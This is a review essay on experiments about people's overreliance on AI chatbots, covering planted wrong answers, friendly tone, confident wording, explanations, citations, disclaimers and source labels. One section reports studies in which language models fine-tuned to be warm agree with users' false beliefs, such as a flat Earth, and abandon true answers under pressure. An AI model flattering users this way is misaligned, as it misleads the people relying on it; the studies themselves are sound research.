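*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 917 participants answered three rounds of three questions about YouTube videos. The videos were up to five minutes long and covered subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. One group had only the videos. The others also had a chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. For some of these participants, the chatbot was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

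In that third round, participants answered 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones without watching the relevant part. Only about 20% of those answers were correct. When participants had watched the relevant part, their accuracy was five to nine points below that of the group with no chatbot. These figures may overstate how much watching protected them, because participants chose whether to watch, and the more careful ones may have been the ones who did.

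Some people who skipped the video may have had reason to trust the chatbot. A helpful chatbot raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points on questions for which people had not watched the relevant part, and by the third round participants could have seen it answer six questions well. Trust built on experience with the same task is closer to automation complacency than to a halo effect between skills. Still, participants had no good reason to assume that the chatbot would never fail, and watching a minute or two of video would have exposed the error.

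Even people who have the source in front of them differ in how well they notice errors. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) showed 338 students and 563 online workers hospital discharge instructions beside a version produced by GPT-4o. Some versions were accurate, and others had medical details altered in three places. People trusted the accurate versions more on average, but the difference was smaller among those who said they habitually relied on AI. Habit may weaken people's scrutiny, or people who find errors hard to spot may rely on AI more. The experimenters measured stated trust, so the results do not show whether anyone would have acted on the altered instructions.

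Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 participants from two universities to complete three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave some false information. The participants ranked items for surviving an emergency, summarised an article and planned a trip, while a browser extension logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the false information influenced the work participants submitted.

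Participants who relied least on the chatbot read the task carefully at the start, moved around the page in small steps and edited text after pasting it. Those who relied most on it tended to skip the careful reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to its replies. Some hesitated over false information and asked follow-up questions, but accepted it anyway. Asking the chatbot again can feel like checking without providing any independent evidence.

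The conditions encouraged reliance because Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits they could hardly meet without it. The logs are also correlational. Heavy copying may lead people to miss errors, but people who already trust a chatbot have less reason to rewrite its answers. The patterns may be useful for designing warnings even if the direction of causation is unknown, provided that they also appear in ordinary work.

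### Confidence in one's own performance

In the first puzzle experiment, people with access to the chatbot reported average confidence of 77.0% in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of puzzles with wrong advice rose. In the video experiment, people given wrong answers by a deceptive chatbot were about as confident as those with a helpful chatbot or none, at around 4.5 out of 5. Confidence was perhaps already too near the top of the scale for the chatbot to raise it.

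People can also misjudge their own performance when a chatbot helps them. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered reasoning questions from the admission test for American law schools. Half of them used AI. The experimenters planted no errors, and offered participants extra money for accurate estimates of their own performance. People did better with ChatGPT, but overestimated how well they had done.

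Without AI, the people who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. This pattern disappeared among the study's ChatGPT users, and those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. Most participants sent no more than one prompt per question, and often just copied the question in and accepted the reply. Robin Welsch, an Aalto professor who worked on the study, interprets this as blind trust.

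Participants in these experiments may be overconfident because they think the chatbot is more accurate than it is, or because they overestimate their ability to spot its mistakes. Only the first is overtrust in the chatbot, and it would be a halo effect only if some other good quality of the chatbot had produced it. To separate the two, researchers could ask participants to estimate both how many questions they got right with the chatbot and how many it would get right on its own.

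### Doctors

Students and online volunteers may follow bad advice because they know too little to judge it. Doctors should be better able to judge medical advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while some of the other group's suggestions contained serious, deliberate errors.

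The doctors who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received good suggestions in all six, according to Patel in the healthcare newsletter *AI-Rx*. The gap may have been larger on the three flawed cases alone. It combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of helpful ones, and separating the two effects would have required a third group without AI.

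Patel concludes that the problem is neurobiology, not education. The trial can't support that, because every doctor in it had taken the 20-hour course. It shows that the training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but untrained doctors might have done worse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a more exact measure because it compared doctors' answers before and after they saw an LLM's advice. The accuracy of the 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM. When they had been wrong and the LLM was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up just over a third of those correct answers. The 64.6% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.0% to 78.4%.

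The same doctors could therefore benefit from the LLM overall and still rely on it too much. They kept a correct answer 92% of the time when the LLM's wrong advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. The cited and uncited answers concerned different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap.

More experienced doctors seem to resist wrong advice better. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside an LLM's estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was appropriate and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. With wrong estimates, diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among trainees early in their training but held steady among advanced trainees.

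*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which even long experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product was simulated and did not involve an LLM. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

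| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not see the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got more than half the mammograms wrong. Lack of knowledge therefore does not fully explain overreliance. The very experienced radiologists could usually read a mammogram correctly, but many abandoned that reading when the system suggested a different one. As in the video experiment, an initial run of good suggestions had given them some reason to defer to the system.

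### Slanted summaries

An LLM can also mislead people by changing the emphasis of something it summarises, even without giving a wrong answer. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

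The share of people who said they would buy was 32 percentage points higher among readers of the summaries, which made them about 62% more likely to say so, not 32% as the university's description implies. Neither figure describes the effect of a typical summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the framing had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. Across the wider set of summaries tested, the LLMs changed the sentiment of the review in 26.5% of cases. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo and several small open models, so newer systems may do this more or less often.

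The people who read the summaries may have reasoned well from the information they had. A favourable account of a radio is a reason to buy it, and nothing they read showed that the original reviewer had been less keen. The result is evidence that slanted text changes decisions, and a slanted summary by a human could have the same effect. To find out whether people trust a summary more because an LLM wrote it, researchers would have to show the same slanted text to two groups and tell only one of them that an AI wrote it.

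## Experiments on a friendly manner

The experiment most like the one with the Belgian instructor would give people the same chatbot answers in either a friendly or a neutral tone. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, friendly greetings hardly changed how often players relied on an agent, but the players saw only the opening words of each reply. In later experiments, people saw whole answers, some of them wrong.

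### Warm and neutral versions of the same answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

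The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers, so both gave the same facts. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. The chatbots' replies to follow-up messages could differ in content, but people sent follow-ups on only 20–25% of questions. They rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

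In the results below, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if warmth had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 times | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 times | .057 |
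| Chose the correct answer, all questions | 1.2 times | .225 |

Doubling the odds is a large effect. Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 57% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth raised agreement with the chatbot's right and wrong answers by almost the same amount, though only one of the two effects was significant at the .05 level. They conclude that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, because people then find conflicting information elsewhere and a friendly tone makes them more likely to side with the chatbot. Two effects of such similar size give little support for that distinction. The pattern looks more like a halo effect, which would also explain why overall accuracy did not fall, since half the answers were right.

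The evidence for any effect is still thin. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the increase in agreement was not significant (p = .077). They also adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, but they collected both ratings after people had seen the warm or neutral answers. If warmth works partly by raising trust, this adjustment hides some of its effect. Adjusting for something warmth may have changed can also create differences that aren't real.

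Warmth did not affect whether people checked the answers. When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned warmth, and four of them said it had counted against the chatbot.

The same three researchers found no such increase in a larger experiment. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. The assistant had the same counterarguments for everyone, but it added praise and emojis for some people, explained the arguments through their job or hobbies for some, and did both for others.

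The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was about seven points smaller when the assistant was only warm or only referred to people's backgrounds. With both features, it was 3.6 points smaller, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither feature had a detectable effect on trust or decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

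Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have revealed an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have looked unprofessional in a discussion of flood risk, but they tested neither idea. The penalty for warmth may also be a chance result, because the experiment could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the one it found. Since the budget question had no correct answer, the experiment measured persuasion and willingness to follow advice, not overreliance. Still, the result weakens the case that a cheerful tone reliably increases a chatbot's influence.

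### Companions, tools and machines

Anthropomorphism is one possible explanation for a halo effect from friendliness. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation without changing any chatbot's tone. Their 470 participants in the United States watched either no video or a video under five minutes long that presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions.

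People who watched the companion video were more inclined to say that LLMs have mental capacities, such as intentions or memory. Their average rating was 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But they rated their trust in LLMs' answers at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among those who watched the tool video. If seeing a chatbot as a companion created a halo effect for its answers, the companion group should have trusted them more than the tool group did.

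In a second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions with two options each, using prewritten answers from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contained the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned. People agreed with Theta about as often after the companion video (76.6% of questions) as after no video (75.8%).

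People who watched the machine video accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups, and accepted slightly more of the consistent ones. They became better at telling the two kinds apart, but this did not necessarily make them better at noticing errors, because half of Theta's consistent answers were wrong too.

Everyone read the same answers, so the videos must have caused any differences between the groups. The results show that people can see LLMs as more human without relying on them more. But a short video about LLMs in general may have less influence than a chatbot that has behaved like a friend for months.

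### Experiments that changed more than tone

Liao and Sundar found a clearer effect of manner on belief in an experiment on false health claims. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the chatbot one question from a list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational.

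Liao and Sundar explain this through the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and subjective judgement. People applied this assumption less to the more conversational chatbot, so on this account they had one less reason to doubt it. Doubting a machine's facts because it lacks human qualities would resemble a horn effect, which a conversational style would weaken.

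The result could also have a more reasonable explanation. Sundar says conversational replies seem tailored to the person's question, and a reply that addresses the question more directly may deserve more belief. Because all the information was false, the experiment can't show whether people would also have found true claims more credible. It measured how credible people found the chatbot, not whether they would have acted on its advice.

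Some participants could also click a button to verify the claims, and nearly half of them did. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Where clicking was optional, those people may have been more doubtful from the start.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people care much more about ability than about friendliness. In the study, 58 people, mostly young adults, talked to nine versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The versions covered every combination of low, medium and high warmth and competence. Participants discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

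| Rating | Medium instead of low warmth | High instead of low warmth | Medium instead of low competence | High instead of low competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +0.53 | +2.56 | +3.02 |
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | +1.31 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Going from low to high competence raised trust almost four times as much as going from low to high warmth. Warmth added about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one. It also made the chatbot seem more human, but did not make up for poor answers.

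These results are still consistent with a small halo effect. Competence should affect trust more than warmth does, and the size of the gap depends partly on how incompetent the researchers made the worst version. Nearly all of the effect of warmth on trust came between low and medium warmth, so people may have trusted a cold chatbot less without trusting a very friendly one any more than a moderately friendly one, which would be a horn effect. The search and flood experiments had no cold chatbot, so they would have missed it.

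Kadambi and colleagues created the versions by giving the chatbot instructions about the content of its replies as well as their tone. A chatbot told to be cold may have given less helpful answers, in which case people were right to trust it less. Another 57 people talked to versions that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood how the person felt, but did not rise when it seemed to share the feeling. Showing understanding also depends partly on content, because the chatbot has to respond to what the person has said.

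### Whether warm models are less accurate

Trusting a chatbot more because it is friendly is a mistake only if friendliness is a poor guide to accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found evidence that friendlier chatbots may even be less accurate. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, by training them further on 3,667 chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

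The warm versions' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

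The training examples were supposed to change only the tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for rewriting them. GPT-4o had to preserve every factual detail, but also validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. Reassurance affects what a response says as well as its tone, so even if every fact in these examples was right, a model might learn from them to avoid unwelcome corrections.

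Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' tone. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to three points above. The warm models did as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

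Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They argue that training a model on casual, multi-turn conversations makes it worse at short factual questions, even with no change of tone, because the two are so different. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table averages their results on three tests that both teams used, covering trivia, misconceptions and medicine.

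| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on original replies | After fine-tuning on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Most of the damage to these models occurred even when they were fine-tuned on the original replies, and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the warm ones. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on this kind of conversation can harm small models, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier experiment kept their accuracy after training on the same kind of conversation. Those models were larger and trained on about a tenth as many conversations, so each team may be right about the models it tested. Fine-tuning the larger models on the original replies would test this more directly.

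Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also show a drawback to warmth. They built a smaller training set that more closely resembled the tests, and warm models trained on it mostly kept their factual accuracy. But all three models scored lower on an honesty test, which measures whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise give as true. Their scores fell from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. Versions trained to use a warm tone only for emotional questions, and a direct, firm or professional tone for others, scored 42%, 51% and 62%.

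Instructing a model to be warm can lower its scores without any fine-tuning. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. The training data can't explain that fall, but the scoring might, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty reply may not contain one. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, so the effect of warmth varies between models and tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warm.

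If warmth lowers a model's accuracy, a halo effect would add to users' overtrust. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of every 100 health questions correctly and its friendly version answers 73. A user who expects 80 from both already overtrusts the friendly one by seven points. If its manner raises her expectation to 85, she overtrusts it by 12. An experiment that gave both versions the same answers would detect only the five points added by the friendly tone.

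This example fits someone who switches on a friendly setting in a chatbot she already uses. Choosing between products is different, because a company with a more accurate model may also have trained it to be warmer. Friendly products could therefore be more accurate on average, even if making any one of them friendlier would lower its accuracy. Neither team compared the warmth and accuracy of the chatbots people choose between.

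## Experiments on confident wording, detail, citations and source labels

Warmth can make a reply more believable without changing the facts in it, and so can a confident tone, speed, detail, citations and the name attached to the reply. Such a feature is evidence of accuracy only if it appears in a larger share of right answers than wrong ones. If a chatbot adds links to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, a link doubles the odds that an answer is right, and users should trust linked answers more. If it adds links to 80% of both, a link's presence alone is not evidence of accuracy, and any trust it adds is a halo effect in the broad sense.

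### Confident wording

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, to read 15 short medical exchanges with a chatbot. The exchanges covered five problems, such as chest pain or a child's high fever, with three exchanges for each. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Eight were meant to sound confident and seven tentative.

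Participants often recognised inaccurate advice. Between 62% and 87% agreed that each accurate reply was accurate, while only 11% to 36% agreed that each inaccurate reply was. They also rated, out of 7, how confident each reply sounded and how willing they would be to follow it. The table shows the average ratings for each type of reply.

| Type of reply | Number of replies | Sounded confident | Would follow the advice |
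|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy strongly affected how confident a reply sounded to participants, while wording had almost no effect. In one blunt, inaccurate reply, the chatbot told a user with heartburn to "just ignore it", claiming that heartburn is never dangerous. Participants rated the confidence of this reply at 4.0, compared with 5.7 for a tentative but accurate reply about a rash.

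A horn effect could explain this. People who had decided the advice was bad may have marked down its tone as well, even though they could read the wording. That would be the strong form of the bias, but in an unexpected direction, with a judgement of accuracy affecting a judgement of manner. However, the replies also differed in other ways. For example, the one about heartburn ended with a disclaimer, which may have made it sound less sure.

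Denecke and Gabarron's study is weak evidence about whether confident wording makes people believe wrong answers. They had an AI tool write the replies and did not check beforehand that readers would notice the difference in tone. No piece of advice appeared in both a confident and a tentative version, and everyone read the replies in the same order. The researchers also judged accuracy themselves, without a clinician. The tentative replies sounded as confident as the others, so the small effect of tone on trust isn't surprising.

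A better test would change only a word or two, such as "definitely" to "probably", so that both versions were equally easy to read and the fluency heuristic could not explain any difference in belief. Readers who trusted the more assertive version more would not necessarily be making a mistake, because assertive wording is useful evidence if the chatbot uses it mainly when it is right.

### Speed and timing

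Response time can suggest confidence without any words, so ease of reading can't explain its effect. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming ran seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 people in each. Participants watched human and AI agents make visual judgments and reported how confident they thought each agent was. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, people judged agents more confident when the agents responded quickly or seemed to find the choice easy, even when this was not justified.

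People tend to answer faster when they are sure, so their speed is often a reasonable clue to their confidence. A chatbot's delay may instead depend on the length of its reply, how busy its servers are, or whether it works through the problem before answering. If that extra work makes the answer more accurate, a user who takes the delay as a sign of doubt will draw the wrong conclusion.

Participants also thought that AI agents were more confident than humans who behaved identically. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this an illusion. The difference was smaller when the agents categorised emotions, and Colombatto and Fleming traced it to people's existing beliefs about the agents' abilities. Someone who expects a machine to be better at a visual task can reasonably expect it to be more confident in its choices. If she is wrong, the mistake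 lies in her belief about the machine's ability and may not be a halo effect.

According to HotHardware's headline, people overestimate the accuracy of "smooth-talking AI". The experiments measured how confident the agents seemed to people, which is different from how accurate they seemed or whether people would follow their advice. To test whether speed affects overreliance, researchers could delay a chatbot's replies at random and compare how often people accept right and wrong answers.

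The way text appears on screen can also affect how credible people find it. In an experiment in Germany, 1,059 people read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, which they believed came from either a chatbot or a scientist. Some saw all the text at once under headings. Others saw it arrive gradually as a chat, with signs that the source was typing. People who saw the chat rated the source as more objective and trustworthy, and the content as more credible, although the researchers had expected the chat to seem less objective.

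Delivering the same content gradually doesn't make it more accurate, so the extra credibility could be a halo effect. But people may also find a few lines at a time easier to read than a full page, and the fluency heuristic would then explain the result. The researchers could have separated these explanations by delivering the text in the same short pieces without the typing signals.

### Explanations and length

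Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how those reasons affect how much people rely on the answers. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two options each, and showed them prewritten answers from a fictitious LLM, again called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

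| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong option often seemed more plausible. As a result, people who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

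Adding an explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the two increases did not differ significantly. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but explanations can still help people if the chatbot is usually right. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 72 of every 100 questions right with explanations and 63 without.

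The explanations did little to help participants judge the answers. To create them, the researchers asked ChatGPT separately why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced an argument for each. Participants who saw no sources rated explanations for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. The share of them who said they would ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28% when it came with an explanation.

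People may trust explanations partly because they take them as a record of how the chatbot worked out the answer. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine of them interpreted its explanations this way, at least in part. A student who shows her working gives a teacher some evidence that she understands the problem. But an LLM's explanation may have little to do with how it produced its answer, so it deserves less credit than the student's working unless readers can check the reasons themselves.

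Kim and colleagues suggest that people without the time or knowledge to assess an explanation rely on surface features such as fluency. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they varied whether an explanation was present but not how fluent it was. Comparing the original explanations with clumsily written versions that gave the same reasons would show how much of the effect came from fluency. If both were equally persuasive, people would have to be responding to the content or to the fact that the chatbot gave reasons at all.

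The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of detail. The explained answers were up to 180 words, while the bare ones were a single sentence, so people may have responded to the extra words, the extra facts or both. Kim and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. To isolate length, researchers would have to pad an answer with sentences that add no information. Length alone would have misled people if the padding made them more confident but no better at rejecting wrong answers.

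More detail can also expose a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were internally inconsistent, while none of the 12 for right answers were. In one, Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

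People who became more suspicious were reasoning well, because a contradiction is good evidence that something in an answer is wrong. But participants still accepted more than two thirds of the contradictory answers, even though the explanations were short and needed no specialist knowledge. It is uncertain how much the contradictions reduced acceptance, because the researchers did not create them. They occurred in the answers to three questions, and people might have found those wrong answers less convincing anyway.

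### Citations

Links to sources had a different effect from explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a halo effect would not explain. The sources were real and generally accurate, so anyone who opened them could find evidence against a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on false AI answers, attributes the difference to the effort of checking. Sources reduce that effort, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

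However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people opened at least one on only about a quarter of the questions that had them. On questions where Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of clicking.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of the justification for Theta's answer from 2.81 to 3.90. People followed fewer wrong answers when they saw sources, but a researcher with only these ratings might have concluded that sources increase overreliance.

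A much larger experiment relied mainly on ratings of this kind, though it also recorded people's clicks and the time they spent on each search. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 adults in the United States answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI search summaries and was the same for everyone. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Because the text was identical, the links must have caused these small effects.

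Li and Aral also tested whether bad links reduced trust. For each participant in the group with links, the answers to three of seven searches contained one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower for these answers, a difference that chance could easily explain. They conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid.

That conclusion is a little stronger than this test supports. Only one link in each altered answer was bad, so a participant who opened another would have found a working page. A loss of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links had added, is also within the margin of error. For the two searches with an irrelevant link, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the bad link cancelled the whole benefit.

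A clearer example comes from an answer that Li and Aral did not alter. When asked about government policies to fight inflation, Google's system listed measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly increased trust in only three answers, and this wrong answer was one of them, even though the cited article could have revealed the error. This is a single case among nine searches, so it can't show how often this happens.

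A halo effect explains the effect of links on trust better than fluency does, because adding links did not change the sentences. But people can also have a good reason to trust an answer with links before opening them. Someone who makes a claim and shows where to check it usually risks being caught if it is false. That reasoning fails if a chatbot adds links whether or not they support its answer, or if hardly anyone opens them. Li and Aral did not compare the accuracy of answers with and without links in ordinary searches, so it is unknown how much more people should trust answers with links.

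Citations can increase overreliance as well as stated trust. In an earlier experiment, the 46 doctors who saw an LLM's advice kept a correct answer far less often when the wrong advice came with a citation, although the cited and uncited advice concerned different questions. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used simple factual questions and gave participants three links that mostly led to accurate information. A doctor with a difficult case may find it harder to tell whether a citation supports the recommendation, and may accept the recommendation just because it has one.

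### Disclaimers and other users' ratings

Chatbot companies often display a general warning that their product can make mistakes. In an earlier experiment, the German researchers who tested gradual delivery showed 508 people a chat about sunscreen, with or without a warning that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for an effect that mattered.

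Many people may not have absorbed the warning, since 55% failed a question about it. But excluding them did not change the results much, so inattention isn't the whole explanation. All the information in the chat was correct, so trusting it less would not have improved anyone's judgement of it. To test whether disclaimers reduce overreliance, researchers would need to include wrong answers too.

Disclaimers had no consistent effect in Denecke and Gabarron's study either. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% across the seven replies with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% across the eight without. The health problems, the advice and the wording of the disclaimers all varied between replies, so the overlap doesn't prove that disclaimers are useless.

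Blanchard and colleagues found similarly weak and mixed results in their review. In one experiment, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

A warning shown beside every reply can help people judge how much to trust a chatbot overall, but not which replies are wrong. People who already know that chatbots make mistakes learn nothing from it and may be right to ignore it. Warnings about the kinds of question a system tends to get wrong are more informative, and Blanchard and colleagues consider them more promising, though the evidence is limited.

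Ratings from other users affected trust more than links did. Some answers in Li and Aral's experiment included a line stating what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The percentages were random, between 65 and 95 in the favourable version and between 5 and 35 in the unfavourable one. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the unfavourable numbers. Fluency can't explain the effect, because the two lines were equally easy to read.

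Participants' reaction was reasonable to a point, because they could not have known that the numbers were invented, and real ratings can contain information about accuracy. But helpfulness and accuracy are separate qualities. If people rate an answer as helpful because it is friendly or well explained, their halo effect also influences the next user who sees the high score.

### Human and AI labels

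If AI had a general halo, people should believe the same advice more when they think a machine wrote it. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested this with 1,502 adults in the United States in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. Each person read advice on three health questions and was told that it came from a licensed nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. The questions were about eating eggs on a low-cholesterol diet, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility.

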